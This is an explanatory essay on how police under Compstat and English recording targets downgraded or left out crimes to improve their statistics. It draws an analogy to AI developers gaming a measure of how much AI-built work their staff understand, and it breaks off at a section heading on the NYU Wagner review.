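# Crime downgrading under Compstat, and how AI developers could game measures of human understanding in the same way

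## What are Compstat, recorded crime and a comprehension indicator?

Compstat, short for "compare statistics", is a way of running a police force by its crime figures. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) began it in 1994. Commanders of the city's precincts, the local police districts, answer at regular meetings for the crime their officers have recorded. Recorded crime in New York fell steeply in the following years, and police forces across the United States and abroad copied the method. Critics, including retired officers, say the figures improved partly because officers under pressure recorded serious offences as less serious ones, a practice known as downgrading, or did not record them at all.

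AI developers may come to face a similar temptation. As AI systems take on more of a developer's programming and research, it may want a comprehension indicator, a measure of how much of that work its own staff still understand. The developer could improve this measure much as a precinct can improve its crime figures, by changing which cases count. The account of policing here is based on audits, surveys and court papers, and the claims about AI are mostly inferred from it.

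### How Compstat works

Compstat depends on recent crime figures. NYPD managers had previously worked from figures that were three to six months old. *Expert Report of Eli B. Silverman, Ph.D. & John A. Eterno, Ph.D* (2014), written for a police officer who was suing the city, describes the replacement, a "Compstat book" with each precinct's figures for the week, the month and the year to date. Analysts also plot the incidents on computer maps, so that police can spot a run of burglaries on a few blocks in time to send officers there.

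The department sets crime-reduction targets for itself and its units, and managers meet to review the latest data and assign credit or blame, according to Rutgers' *The Crime Numbers Game*, a review of a book of that name by the same two scholars. If robberies have gone up, a commander has to explain why, and say what he is doing about it, in front of people who help decide his next posting. A run of bad figures can therefore keep him from being promoted.

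Police Chief Magazine's *The CompStat Process* summarises the system as regularly collecting, analysing and mapping crime data, and holding police managers accountable for their performance as measured by those data. The data help a commander decide where to put his officers and help his superiors judge him. The commander also runs the station whose officers write the reports that the data come from.

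Compstat spread widely. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) cites a 2011 survey of 326 member agencies by the Police Executive Research Forum, an association of police leaders. Of the 166 agencies that answered, 79 per cent used Compstat, and 52 per cent said they had started between 2006 and 2010. The 79 per cent figure is probably too high for American policing as a whole, because about half the agencies did not reply and the association's members may well be keener on new management methods than other departments. Rutgers gives a lower figure of at least a third of the country's 515 largest departments. A 2007 study found that every agency serving 250,000 people or more used computers to analyse and map crime, but this is weaker evidence of Compstat's spread because a department can map crime without holding Compstat meetings.

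### Recorded crime and index crime

Recorded crime means the offences that the police enter in their records. It is smaller than the number of offences that victims report, which is smaller again than the number that people commit. The gaps can be large. In 2013 the police in England and Wales recorded 3.7 million offences, while a household survey put crimes against households and resident adults at 7.5 million, according to HMIC's *Crime recording* (2014), an interim report by the inspectorate of police forces there. (The two counts do not cover quite the same offences. The survey leaves out fraud, for instance, and for obvious reasons it cannot interview murder victims.)

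Much of the gap between recorded and actual crime arises without any dishonesty. Many victims never call the police because they are afraid or embarrassed, or expect nothing to come of it. The number of officers also matters. Eterno and colleagues cite earlier research in which having more officers was associated with more crime reports. They also cite the criminologist David Bayley, who listed 19 factors that affect how closely police figures match actual crime, only one of which is wilful suppression by the police. Bayley concluded that nobody should judge police performance by these figures without evidence that the factors are negligible, or at least stable between the times or places being compared.

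Compstat meetings concentrate on index crime, the serious offences that make up the headline crime rate in the United States, including murder, rape, robbery, serious assault, burglary and theft. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) long added these up without weighting them, so that a murder and a theft each counted as one. It has since stopped publishing the sum, which politicians had been using to rank cities. *Managing Crime Counts* (Smith and Purtell, 2006) observes that local officials still calculate it themselves. By that measure, New York in 2006 had the lowest rate of the 25 largest American cities. Because the sum is unweighted, common offences dominate it, and a city that records fewer thefts can show a large fall in "serious crime" with no change in its murders.

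### From a call to a total in New York

Smith and Purtell give a good account of how an offence becomes a statistic in New York. Their study received money from the New York City Police Foundation and relied on written procedures and conversations with senior officers, so it describes how the department intended the process to run in 2006.

In one of their examples, a visitor leaves her suitcase at the kerb while she hails a taxi, and turns round to find it gone. She first has to judge whether she has been the victim of a crime and whether it is worth a call. If she calls 911, the operator decides how to describe the event. An officer then goes to the scene and radios back his own classification, which is added to the record of the call. He also writes a "scratch report", a first account on paper, which department policy requires him to keep even if he later completes the formal complaint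 report. The call record and the scratch report both exist before anyone has settled what the offence will count as.

The officer has to fit the victim's story to a category in the complaint report. She will probably say that she was "robbed", but no thief confronted her, so in law this is larceny, the American term for theft. The value of the suitcase and its contents is harder to settle, because nobody can look up the right answer. If it is above $1,000, the offence is grand larceny, a felony; below that, it is petit larceny, a misdemeanour. Suppose the case held two business suits that she bought two years ago. She may be thinking of her insurance claim and name a high figure, while the officer may think of what used suits sell for.

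That guess matters for the NYPD's Compstat figures, which separate thefts above $1,000 from those below. Valuing a suitcase at $1,100 rather than $900 puts its theft among the serious offences that a commander has to answer for. The guess doesn't change the FBI's total, which includes every larceny, whatever the value.

Other classifications are awkward because officers may be reluctant to apply a rule even when it is fairly clear. By law, an assault that causes an injury and involves a weapon or an object is a felony assault. The NYPD reads this to include a superficial scratch from a thrown telephone. Some officers, supervisors and prosecutors find this absurd and think a felony should involve at least a trip to hospital.

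He must also decide how to count an incident that contains several offences. American police forces rank offences by seriousness and count only the most serious, so they count an attack that includes both a robbery and a lesser assault as one robbery.

The officer's supervisor then checks the report, and others at precinct and borough level may check it too. Two central units, the Quality Assurance Division and the Data Integrity Unit, may also examine it. Any of these reviewers can disagree with the heading. The first reviewers work under the commander whose figures are at stake, while the Data Integrity Unit reports to a deputy commissioner. A prosecutor will later form her own view of the case, but the official count reflects only the judgement of the police.

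### The same theft in England and Wales

All 43 police forces in England and Wales record crime under the Home Office Counting Rules, which the interior ministry issues and revises every April. HMIC describes the rules as they stood in 2014. They specified which offences to count, when to record a crime and under which heading, and how many crimes to enter for a single incident. The general rules ran to 24 pages and the annexes on particular offences to more than 400, covering some 1,500 types of offence. HMIC notes that even at that length the rules were open to interpretation.

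Since 2002 the Counting Rules have included the National Crime Recording Standard, which aims to make the police pay proper attention to victims and to make all forces record crime in the same way. Its first requirement is that the police register every report of an incident, whether or not it looks like a crime. If the visitor loses her suitcase in Manchester and rings the police control room, the call-handler opens an incident log, and someone decides, perhaps later, whether to create a crime record. If she reaches a crime-recording unit directly, the call-handler may create the crime record during the call.

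The police must record a crime if, on the balance of probability, the circumstances the victim reports amount to a crime in law and there is no credible evidence to the contrary. In most cases the victim's own belief that a crime took place is enough. The police do not have to be able to prove it, and they must record it even if the victim refuses to give her details or wants no further action. The staff who take the report are supposed to ask a few questions to establish the facts and leave the investigation for later. They should normally record the crime within 72 hours, or within seven days if something outside their control delays them, such as being unable to reach the victim.

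The test is stricter for offences with no individual victim, such as drug possession, which the police record only if they have evidence for each element of the offence. The rule is also different for reports from bystanders. If a passer-by sees someone snatch the suitcase, but the police cannot trace its owner or anyone acting for her, they log a "crime-related incident" instead of a crime. HMIC notes that this rule stops the police from recording some crimes that come to their attention.

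The police then decide how many crimes to record. A burglar who takes car keys from a house and drives off in the car has committed two offences, but if there is one victim, the police record one crime. If a gang assaults two people, the police record two crimes. HMIC says the police sometimes make mistakes at this step.

The police can also cancel a crime record, which is called no-criming in England and Wales. They may do this if, for example, the suitcase turns up in the hotel lobby where its owner had left it. They can also cancel a record on a few other grounds, such as that the offence belongs to another force's area or is already part of another recorded crime. If the ground is that no crime happened, the police need additional verifiable information to show this. In one case that HMIC describes, a man reported cash missing from an upstairs room. A camera covering one way in showed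 no intruder, and there were no muddy boot prints despite a large puddle by the other. The force decided that he was not telling the truth and cancelled the burglary record. The inspectors held that it should have stood, since the missing boot prints were grounds for suspicion but did not establish that there had been no burglary.

In each force, the force crime registrar makes the final decisions on recording and no-criming. The registrar also trains staff, audits the records and answers to a chief officer of the same force. A national registrar maintains the rules but cannot overturn a force's decision. Forces send their figures to the Home Office, which checks them for anomalies. The Office for National Statistics also checks for obvious anomalies, but otherwise accepts the data as given and publishes them every quarter. In England and Wales, as in New York, the police therefore make the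 decisions that produce the figures by which they are meant to be judged.

### Campbell's law and a measure of understanding

In 1976 the American social psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Eterno and colleagues apply this law to Compstat. The second half of Campbell's law, which people quote less often, is that the activity the indicator was meant to monitor suffers too. In the suitcase example, an officer who knows what his commander wants to see may put the value at $900, which makes the figure for serious theft wrong. Smith and Purtell point out that more serious crimes also get more follow-up, so the police will probably do less to find the suitcase. The law describes a tendency, and Campbell admitted that most of his evidence for it was anecdotal. Estimating how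 distorted a particular figure is takes evidence about that figure.

A comprehension indicator is the share of a developer's in-scope AI-built work that the humans responsible for it can show they understand. "AI-built" covers code, experiments and components that AI systems produced wholly or largely, and the scope rule decides which of these items the indicator covers. The scope rule therefore affects both the number of items counted as understood and the total they are divided by. Suppose that a company counts every software change in which an AI system wrote most of the lines. There are 1,000 of these, and its engineers can explain 600, so the score is 60 per cent. If the company then excludes changes that a human edited before release, and this removes 200 changes that nobody could explain, the score rises to 600 out of 800, or 75 per cent, though the engineers understand no more than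 before. Neither rule is absurd, because where "largely" begins is a matter of judgement. The company that reports the score will make that judgement unless someone else sets the scope rule.

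## How can the figures improve when crime does not fall?

A precinct's crime figures can fall because people commit fewer crimes there, or because the police record fewer of the crimes committed. Police can leave a crime out, or make it look less serious, at any point from the victim's first call to a review of the file weeks later. Eterno and colleagues collected examples from comments that retired New York officers wrote at the end of an anonymous survey. The comments are only a sentence or two long and give no case numbers to check, so they are better evidence of how officers downgraded crimes than of how often.

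### From the first call to the cancelled record

The simplest method is to make reporting a crime so inconvenient that the victim gives up. An officer who retired in 2003 wrote that the police told victims they had to report crimes at a station house. Officer Adrian Schoolcraft taped roll calls at which supervisors told entire shifts not to take a robbery report from a victim who would not come back to the station house. This instruction violated the department's own procedures.

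In England, some police forces made victims prove that they had been robbed. *Written Evidence from Dr Rodger Patrick*, a retired chief inspector's 2013 submission to Parliament, traces this to a national campaign against street robbery. Officers noticed that people were reporting stolen mobile phones late, and that phone companies were advising customers to tell the police so that their insurance claims would be valid. They concluded that many of the reports were false. Patrick objects that only 51 per cent of robbery victims in a national survey had gone to the police. Many of the reports the police did receive could still have been false, so the officers may have been partly right, but their policy put the burden of proof on every victim. Patrick cites a newspaper story about a Birmingham schoolboy robbed at gunpoint, whose parents said the police told them to either sign a form saying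 the report was false and pay an £80 fine, or face a court summons.

If the victim reaches an officer, the officer can decline to write a crime report, or log the event as something other than a crime. One of the New York retirees recalled larcenies being recorded as "lost property". *Juking the Stats* (Moskos, 2010) gives the example of a tourist who reports a robbery to officers who know she is on the next flight back to Germany. They record it as lost property. In England the entry might be a suspicious incident or a domestic dispute. *Police failure to record crime under-estimated by HMIC*, a summary by the think tank Civitas of a book by Rodger Patrick, calls this the easiest way for a force to escape detection. Police can also merge several crimes into one. Patrick told MPs that officers would record break-ins to five or six cars in the same street as a single offence, although the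 cars had different owners (Public Administration Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2013).

An officer who records a crime can still classify it as a less serious one. A New York officer who retired in 2005 wrote that a commanding officer might "suggest" that a burglary was a criminal trespass. Burglary requires that the intruder meant to commit a crime once inside, so it is easy to reclassify as trespass when nothing is missing. Peter Barron, a retired detective chief superintendent from London's Metropolitan Police, told MPs about a clearer case, in which police recorded chisel marks on a fourth-storey window as criminal damage instead of attempted burglary. He added that burglary victims receive a set package of support, but victims whose cases police record as criminal damage receive nothing.

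Constable James Patrick, who was serving in the same force and is not related to Rodger Patrick, described a category called "theft-snatch", which the Home Office did not recognise. In his borough, some internal reports showed street robberies up by 400 per cent. A couple of days later, the same reports would show no change in robbery and a large rise in theft-snatch.

In New York, an officer can downgrade a theft by recording a lower value for the stolen goods. Moskos describes a stolen $2,000 laptop that sells on eBay for less than $1,000. Both prices are real, but using the lower one makes the theft a misdemeanor instead of a felony.

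Police can also split an offence into its parts. Robbery is roughly theft by force, so most robberies include a theft and some kind of assault. An officer who retired in 2008 recalled a clear robbery that was recorded as larceny and assault, two misdemeanors. Someone had told him that the victim couldn't identify the robber, "so what's the difference". The police then have two records instead of one, but the precinct has one fewer serious crime to explain at Compstat. The FBI's total doesn't change, because it includes the larceny, but the number of robberies within it falls.

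Finally, the police can cancel the record of a crime, which is called "no-criming" it. *Target-culture in Kent police* (Williams, 2013) reports that Kent police no-crimed 30 per cent of reported rapes in 2010/11, against 12 per cent nationally. A high rate doesn't show that the cancellations were wrong, but inspectors who examined the force's no-crimes found that a quarter of them were wrong, according to BBC News' *Kent Police 'inaccurately recorded crimes', HMIC finds*. James Patrick said he had read files on sexual offences in which London detectives began by attacking the victim's allegation.

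### Counts and rates

Each of these methods lowers a count of serious crimes. Governments have also judged the police by the detection rate, which is crimes solved divided by crimes recorded. Rodger Patrick's *A Tangled Web* (2014) describes forces under pressure to improve both figures. Leaving crimes out always lowers the count, but its effect on the detection rate depends on whether those crimes were solved.

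Take a force that records 1,000 burglaries and solves 150 of them, a detection rate of 15 per cent. Suppose that it had left 250 of the unsolved burglaries unrecorded. Recorded burglary would be 750, a quarter lower, and the detection rate would be 150 out of 750, or 20 per cent. The police would have caught no more burglars. (The software company in the earlier example raised its score in the same way.)

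James Patrick said colleagues in the London unit that reviews crime reports had told him that officers kept some cases logged as "crime-related incidents", the heading for certain reports from third parties, and recorded a crime only once they had a result. A force that did this with every case would have a detection rate of 100 per cent, however many crimes it failed to solve. His account is second-hand, and he did not say how many cases officers had treated this way.

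The general rule takes a little algebra. Suppose a force has N recorded cases and has solved U of them. It removes k cases, of which a fraction q are solved. The denominator loses k and the numerator loses qk, so the new detection rate is

(U − qk) / (N − k)

The old rate was U/N. The new one is higher exactly when

N(U − qk) > U(N − k)

NU appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is Nqk < Uk, which is the same as

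q < U/N

So the rate goes up whenever the police have solved a smaller share of the removed cases than of the whole caseload. It goes up by k(U/N − q)/(N − k), so the increase grows with the number of cases removed and with the gap between the two shares.

The removed cases therefore don't all have to be unsolved. If the force with 1,000 burglaries drops 200, of which it has solved 20, it is left with 130 solved out of 800. Its rate rises from 15 to 16.25 per cent, because only 10 per cent of the dropped cases were solved. A mixed batch is also easier to defend, since the force can truthfully say that it dropped some solved cases too.

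If the force had solved 40 of the 200, the rate would fall to 110 out of 800, or 13.75 per cent, although the count of burglaries would be just as low. A commander who has to improve both figures therefore does best to drop the cases he is least likely to solve, such as a robbery whose victim can't identify the robber.

Moving cases to a less serious heading can raise the detection rates under both headings. A police force might record 500 robberies and solve 100 (20 per cent), and record 2,000 thefts and solve 100 (5 per cent). It then relabels 100 of the robberies as thefts, including 10 that were solved. The robbery rate becomes 90 out of 400, or 22.5 per cent, and the theft rate becomes 110 out of 2,100, or 5.2 per cent. Both rates rise because the relabelled cases had a detection rate of 10 per cent, which is lower than the original rate for robberies but higher than the one for thefts.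 The force's overall rate stays at 8 per cent, so anyone who looks only at the separate headings will see an improvement that did not happen.

A detection rate can also fall because more crimes are recorded. In England and Wales, the rate halved from 26 per cent in the year to March 2014 to 13 per cent four years later, according to The Conversation's *A policing paradox*. Recorded crime rose over those years, but that explains only part of the fall, because the police also solved fewer cases.

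### Patrick's typology

British police call the methods for making crimes disappear from the figures "cuffing", after the magician who hides things up his sleeve. Rodger Patrick's doctoral thesis, *Performance Management, gaming and police practice* (2009), lists cuffing as one of four kinds of gaming. "Nodding" means inducing an offender to admit to extra crimes. In one version, officers take a prisoner for a drive and he nods at houses he has supposedly burgled. "Stitching" means fabricating evidence against a suspect. "Skewing" means moving staff to whatever the government measures, such as from child protection to burglary. The extra officers may well solve more burglaries, so the improved burglary figure can be accurate even though children are worse protected.

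Grace (2021), in *The perverse impact of performance measures on policing*, added a fifth kind, "materialising", in which officers seek out minor offences that they can solve on the spot. An officer who finds cannabis in someone's pocket, for example, records a new crime and solves it at the same time. If a force with 1,000 crimes and 150 solved adds 100 cases like this, its detection rate rises from 15 per cent to nearly 23 per cent (250 out of 1,100). Recorded crime also rises by 100, so materialising hurts a force whose target is to reduce crime.

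Grace's evidence is mainly about timing. From 2002 to 2008 the government had a target for the number of "offences brought to justice", and a caution or an on-the-spot fine counted towards it as much as a conviction. Cautions, warnings and fines rose from 22 to 23 per cent of qualifying outcomes in 2000 to 2003 to 43 per cent in 2007, and had fallen to 17 per cent by 2018. This pattern is consistent with gaming, but Grace points out that the government had asked for more offences brought to justice and had introduced the new fines and warnings. Officers who used them were arguably doing what the government wanted.

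One public order offence in Grace's data counted towards this target, but until 2014 it also counted as a violent crime. Fines for it peaked in 2006, two years before the target ended. Officers increasingly fined people for being drunk and disorderly instead, which counted towards neither the target nor the violent crime figures. Grace treats this as possible cuffing, but says the two offences are so alike in law that the statistics alone can't establish it.

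### Error, judgement and intent

An officer who records a burglary as a trespass may be protecting his commander's figures. He may instead be unaware of the rule, or believe that the intruder didn't mean to steal anything. The complaint report can look the same in each case.

Officers' ignorance of the rules is a plausible explanation. The London unit that told James Patrick about the delayed records blamed part of the problem on officers who did not understand the Counting Rules. Some were asking whether they had enough evidence to charge someone, which the rules do not require. But the same unit also said that officers disliked having unsolved sexual offences on record. In a 2013 analysis that Rodger Patrick quotes, the Office for National Statistics suggested that some officers might record a crime only "if detected" because their training had lapsed. If so, a misunderstanding could inflate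 the detection rate in the same way as a deliberate scheme.

Reasonable people differ on some cases. Moskos, who is critical of the pressure for numbers, thinks that false reports are more common than the public realises, and that the German tourist he describes may have wanted a police report for a fraudulent insurance claim. In The Conversation's *Unreported crime stats show a fundamental problem can’t be fixed with ‘efficiency’*, Jeff Farrar, then the lead on crime recording for the Association of Chief Police Officers, named professional judgement in the interests of victims as one cause of inaccurate records, along with workload, targets, poor knowledge of the rules and weak supervision.

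Judgement calls can bias a total even when each one is defensible. Barron told the MPs that managers in some London boroughs went through individual crimes at a daily meeting, looking for opportunities to count them as something other than a priority crime. Suppose 100 cases could arguably be either robbery or theft, and officers have recorded 50 as each. If the managers review only the 50 robberies and relabel 20 as thefts on arguable grounds, recorded robbery falls by 20, and nobody has checked whether any of the original 50 thefts should have been robberies.

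A constant bias lowers the level of recorded crime but doesn't make it fall from year to year. Moskos observes that it hardly matters if police reclassify a tenth of felonies, as long as they do so every year. If people commit 1,000 robberies a year and the police always downgrade 100, the figure stays at 900. The first year of downgrading will show a fall, but the police have to downgrade more to show another. A commander who stops downgrading will see an increase, and so will an honest successor.

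Checking a crime report only for consistency reveals little about intent. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Crime Stats Audit* (2023) compared the officer's written account with the offence code in a sample of assault-related reports, and found the wrong code on 3.1 per cent. The auditors did not try to verify the accounts, and if an officer leaves the weapon out of his account and picks the code for a minor assault, the two will match. In New York, three former prosecutors who reviewed the police department's auditing found that "egregious" errors persisted in certain precincts even though supervisors had checked the reports. According to Eterno and colleagues, the reviewers thought that the supervisors might be checking badly or, at worst, complicit.

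Grace, who spent more than 130 hours on patrol with English officers in 2011, saw them fit their records of an offence to the category they had chosen. One officer, fining a woman who had reportedly slapped a doorman, said "you have to be careful what you write", because the rules did not allow that kind of fine for an assault. After a brawl in which someone lost a tooth, officers who were issuing fines for disorderly behaviour debated whether to collect the CCTV footage, since it would show that the offence was more serious. They knew they were downgrading it, but the reasons they gave had little to do with crime figures. They said that a fine spared everyone a day in court, and that a court might have imposed a smaller one.

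## Did the New York police downgrade crimes, and how far did that distort the trend?

Some New York officers did downgrade crimes. The police department's own investigators confirmed it in one precinct, and hundreds of retired officers say they knew of crime reports altered to improve the figures. Crime in the city still fell a great deal after 1990, and even widespread downgrading could explain only a modest part of that fall. It could explain a much larger share of the smaller fall reported after 2001.

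Outsiders had little chance to check the reports themselves. Mark Pomerantz, a former federal prosecutor who chaired a city commission on police corruption, asked to see them, but the NYPD refused. Mayor Michael Bloomberg backed the department, and Pomerantz resigned in 2005. Eterno and colleagues therefore turned to people who used to write the reports.

### The 2012 survey of retired officers

The NYPD keeps a voluntary register of retired officers so that it can send them information and call on them in emergencies. A retired officer gave the researchers access, and in March 2012 they e-mailed a questionnaire to the 4,069 people on it with working addresses. After two reminders they had 1,962 replies, a response rate of 48 per cent. They dropped 45 people who had retired before 1981 and 147 who gave no usable retirement year, which left 1,770. About 60 per cent of these had been police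 officers or detectives, and the rest had held higher ranks.

The main question was whether respondents had "personal knowledge of any instance in which crime reports were changed" to make the numbers look better than they were. The researchers also asked, on a scale from 1 (least) to 10 (most), how much pressure precinct staff had felt from their managers to do various things.

| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
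| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answered the main question | 469 | 403 | 860 |
| Knew of altered reports | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Knew of five or more instances | 15.4% | 13.4% | 28.5% |
| Mean pressure to reduce index crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Mean pressure to downgrade index crime | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Mean pressure to report crime accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

The first two groups differ little. In samples of this size, chance alone could produce a four-percentage-point gap in knowledge of altered reports, and the difference in pressure to downgrade isn't statistically significant either. The large increase is among officers who retired after 2001, when Bloomberg was mayor and Raymond Kelly ran the department. Eterno and colleagues suggest this is because recorded crime had already fallen by more than 60 per cent by 2001, so each further fall was harder to achieve honestly.

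The researchers ran a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of answering "yes" change with each factor while the others stay fixed. Each extra point of pressure to downgrade crimes was associated with 36 per cent higher odds of knowing about altered reports, and each extra point of pressure to report accurately with 12 per cent lower odds. The odds rose by almost 4 per cent with each later year of retirement, or 47 per cent over a decade. Sex, race, education, marital status and rank made no detectable difference. The model classified 75 per cent of respondents correctly, compared with about 56 per cent for guessing "no" every time.

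This result is weaker evidence that pressure causes downgrading than it looks, because the same people reported both the pressure and the downgrading. An officer who once saw a supervisor turn a burglary into a trespass will probably report both that he knew of an altered report and that there was pressure to downgrade. The best predictor in the model therefore measures nearly the same thing as the outcome it predicts.

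### How far to trust the answers

Retirees with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Fuller, in *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?*, asked how these self-selected respondents differed from retired officers in general, and doubted that a survey alone could establish how widespread the practice was. Eterno and colleagues think the bias probably runs the other way, since people who volunteer to help their old employer in an emergency are likely to be fond of it. It's hard to say who is right. But 758 people said they knew of altered reports, which would be about 19 per cent of those contacted even if everyone who didn't reply would have answered "no". That gives a minimum for the overall level, but it doesn't confirm the trend.

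The answers may also include hearsay. The researchers chose the words "personal knowledge" to exclude rumour, but they concede that such knowledge could come from a third person. They think it very unlikely that many respondents were describing the same event. The officers had worked in different decades and across 76 precincts and many other units, and their written comments showed no sign of repetition. I expect that to hold for ordinary cases but less well for notorious ones.

 

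The 55.5 per cent is a share of officers, and it can't be converted into a share of crimes. If a commander alters one report in a precinct of 100 officers and they all hear of it, all 100 can truthfully answer "yes".

Memory and career length complicate the comparison between periods. Eterno and colleagues told everyone who had retired in 1994 or later to answer only about events from 1994 onwards. An officer who retired in 1996 had two years to report on, while one who retired in 2010 had 16 and so had more chances to see an altered report. This exaggerates the difference between the second and third groups, and may hide an increase between the first and second. The first and third groups are easier to compare, because officers who retired before Compstat were answering about their whole careers. But those officers were remembering events at least 18 years old and may have forgotten some.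 The survey also can't be used to date the manipulation precisely. Someone who retired in 2003 counts in the third group, although most of his Compstat years came before Bloomberg took office.

Among the officers who retired before Compstat, nearly a third knew of altered reports. Compstat may have made downgrading more common, but New York officers were already doing it.

### The earlier survey and its critics

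Silverman and Eterno had carried out a smaller survey in 2008 of retired officers who had reached the rank of captain or above. They received 491 completed questionnaires, 309 of them from officers who had served in the Compstat era. About half of the 309 knew of changes to crime reports. Such changes could be legitimate, because supervisors are supposed to correct mistakes, so the researchers also asked whether the changes were ethical. *Expert Report of Eli B. Silverman, Ph.D. & John A. Eterno, Ph.D* states that, of the 160 who answered, 53.8 per cent called them highly unethical and another 23.8 per cent moderately unethical. Some 86 former commanders, or 28 per cent of the 309, therefore knew of changes that they considered highly unethical.

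The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, published a long attack on this survey. It objected that nobody could tell when the respondents had retired, how many separate incidents they had in mind, or whether they had seen the changes or only heard of them. It argued that if someone asked retired editors of the New York Times whether they knew of a reporter inventing quotations, they would all say yes, because they all remember one famous case. It also pointed out that the captains' union had paid for the study, and that the researchers had not disclosed how many officers from before Compstat knew of changes.

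The 2012 survey addresses some of this. It records when respondents retired and includes a figure for the period before Compstat and a rough count of instances, though it doesn't separate witnesses from people who had only heard a story. It also undermines a finding from 2008, when officers from the Compstat era rated the department's demand for honest statistics at 6.52 out of 10, against 7.18 among those who had retired earlier. The Manhattan Institute called this meager evidence, since the two groups might use the scale differently. In 2012, the most recent retirees rated pressure for accuracy almost exactly the same as those who had retired before Compstat.

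The department's defenders also point to its audits. According to the Manhattan Institute, the NYPD checked 29,277 crime reports in 1999 and 47,510 in 2009, even though crime had fallen, and the proportion it found misclassified fell from 4.4 per cent in 2000 to 1.5 per cent in 2009. The department had confirmed 11 cases of deliberate misreporting since 2002, and four commanders had lost their commands. According to Rutgers, the department and its supporters blame such cases on a few "bad apples". A retired officer told the Manhattan Institute that hiding a significant amount of crime would take a conspiracy running from patrol officers up to the commander, and that the people involved could not keep it secret.

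### The 81st Precinct

Adrian Schoolcraft's recordings from Brooklyn's 81st Precinct suggest that much less coordination is enough. At a roll call on 12 October 2009, a supervisor told officers that if robbery victims would not go back to see the detectives, "then there is no 61 taken" (a 61 is a crime complaint report). Rutgers describes another secret tape, on which a supervisor told officers not to take a robbery report if they expected the prosecutor to drop the case. Such orders work if the officers who hear them comply, even if those officers don't think of themselves as conspirators.

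Police later entered Schoolcraft's apartment and took him to a mental hospital, which held him for six days. Police said a fire department lieutenant thought he might be emotionally disturbed and would not let him refuse medical attention. Silverman and Eterno reply that he sounds lucid on the recording he made that night, and that a department psychologist had said he was not a danger to himself or others. They wrote as experts for Schoolcraft's side in his lawsuit, so their account is partisan. The city settled the suit in 2015 for $600,000, and no jury ruled on his claims.

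The better evidence about crime figures comes from the NYPD itself. Its Quality Assurance Division investigated Schoolcraft's allegations and completed a report in June 2010, which the department kept secret until the Village Voice obtained it in 2012. The investigators confirmed nearly everything he had alleged about crime reports, and described "a concerted effort to deliberately underreport crime in the 81st precinct". These findings went against the department's own interest, which makes them more credible. But the report covers only one of 76 precincts, and the division investigated that one because of Schoolcraft's tapes.

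A case from the 50th Precinct, which Silverman and Eterno take from a 2004 Newsday series, is more ambiguous. Recorded crime there fell by 26 per cent in three years under a commander whose subordinates said he personally read reports two or three times to see whether felonies could be downgraded. It rose by 11 per cent in the first ten weeks after he left. An end to the downgrading could explain the rise, but ten weeks is a short period and crime itself may have increased.

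Downgrading can also stop the police from catching criminals. A retired detective told the Village Voice that while questioning a rape suspect, he discovered six earlier attacks by the same man. According to Rutgers' account, patrol supervisors had recorded them as lesser crimes, mostly criminal trespass. If they had been recorded as rapes, a pattern might have appeared on the Compstat maps while the man was still at large.

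### Checks against other records

Eterno and colleagues compare the police figures with emergency room visits. New York hospitals recorded 25,181 visits for assault in 1999 and 47,779 in 2006, an increase of 90 per cent. Visits for assaults with firearms rose from 224 to 514. Over the same years the NYPD reported that assaults fell by nearly half.

The hospital figures can't be a full count, at least for shootings. The city had more than 600 murders in 1999, and gunmen usually wound several people for each one they kill, so 224 visits must be a small fraction of the victims. The figures may leave out admitted patients or cover only some hospitals. Eterno and colleagues attribute them to the city's health department but cite the corporation that runs the public hospitals. They also don't establish that the same hospitals reported in both years or coded injuries in the same way. If the hospitals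 recorded a larger share of cases in the later year, the count could double without any increase in violence.

Hospital admissions for assault, which Rutgers also reports, rose by only 15 per cent. They should have risen much more if violence had doubled, but they should not have risen at all if serious assaults had fallen by half. The admissions are therefore better evidence against the police figures than the emergency room visits are. Admissions and police figures could disagree because police downgraded crimes, because some victims never called the police, or because hospitals changed whom they admit.

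Franklin Zimring, a criminologist who credits the NYPD with much of the fall in crime, checked police figures for murder, robbery, burglary and car theft against health statistics, insurance claims and victim surveys. He found strong correlations. He accepts that every police force he knows of downgrades some crimes, but thinks the downgrading is too small to discredit New York's figures.

Zimring's checks don't cover felony assault, rape or grand larceny, where an officer's judgement matters more. Because they leave out assault, his results and the hospital admissions data can both be accurate. Two of the four crimes he did check, murder and car theft, are also unusually hard to hide, since a murder leaves a body and stolen cars are usually insured.

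Eterno and Silverman have replied to him that the medical examiner, who supplies the independent count of murders, is not free of police influence, but hiding hundreds of bodies a year would take a great deal of influence. Their argument about car theft is stronger. They say that since 1999 the police have questioned the owners of stolen cars at length and made them return to the scene, which discourages some from filing claims. If so, the police and insurance figures would both fall and would still match. Smith and Purtell defend the questioning because it exposes frauds, such as drivers who report a leased car stolen after exceeding its mileage limit. Most honest owners would presumably put up with an interview to be paid for a car.

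Recorded and true crime figures can also correlate strongly when the police hide a growing share of crimes. Suppose the true number of robberies over four years is 1,000, 800, 600 and 400, and the police record 95, 90, 85 and then 80 per cent of them. The recorded figures are 950, 720, 510 and 320. Their correlation with the true figures is 0.999, but they show a fall of 66 per cent when the true fall is 60 per cent. Correlations like Zimring's therefore can't rule out moderate downgrading, but they would be hard to obtain if the fall were mostly invented.

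Victim surveys ask people what happened to them, so they can capture crimes that the police did not record. Smith and Purtell report that two Justice Department researchers, Patrick Langan and Matthew Durose, found that New York's police figures tracked the national victim survey closely, and more closely after 1994 than before. This is good evidence that the fall in crime in the 1990s was real. But Langan and Durose's study dates from 2003, which is too early to test most of the period in which retired officers reported the most manipulation.

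Downgrading felonies to misdemeanors should increase the number of misdemeanors. The Manhattan Institute says that misdemeanors fell along with felonies. In the figures Eterno and Silverman obtained for 2000 to 2009, however, felony assaults fell by 42 per cent and misdemeanor assaults by only 9 per cent. Burglaries fell by 41 per cent, while criminal trespass, the heading under which some officers said they hid burglaries, rose by 70.7 per cent. Downgrading could produce this pattern, but so could more enforcement and more reporting. Police record many trespasses because they seek out and arrest trespassers, and an NYPD official quoted by Smith and Purtell thought that greater attention to domestic violence had increased reports of minor assaults.

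### The NYU Wagner review

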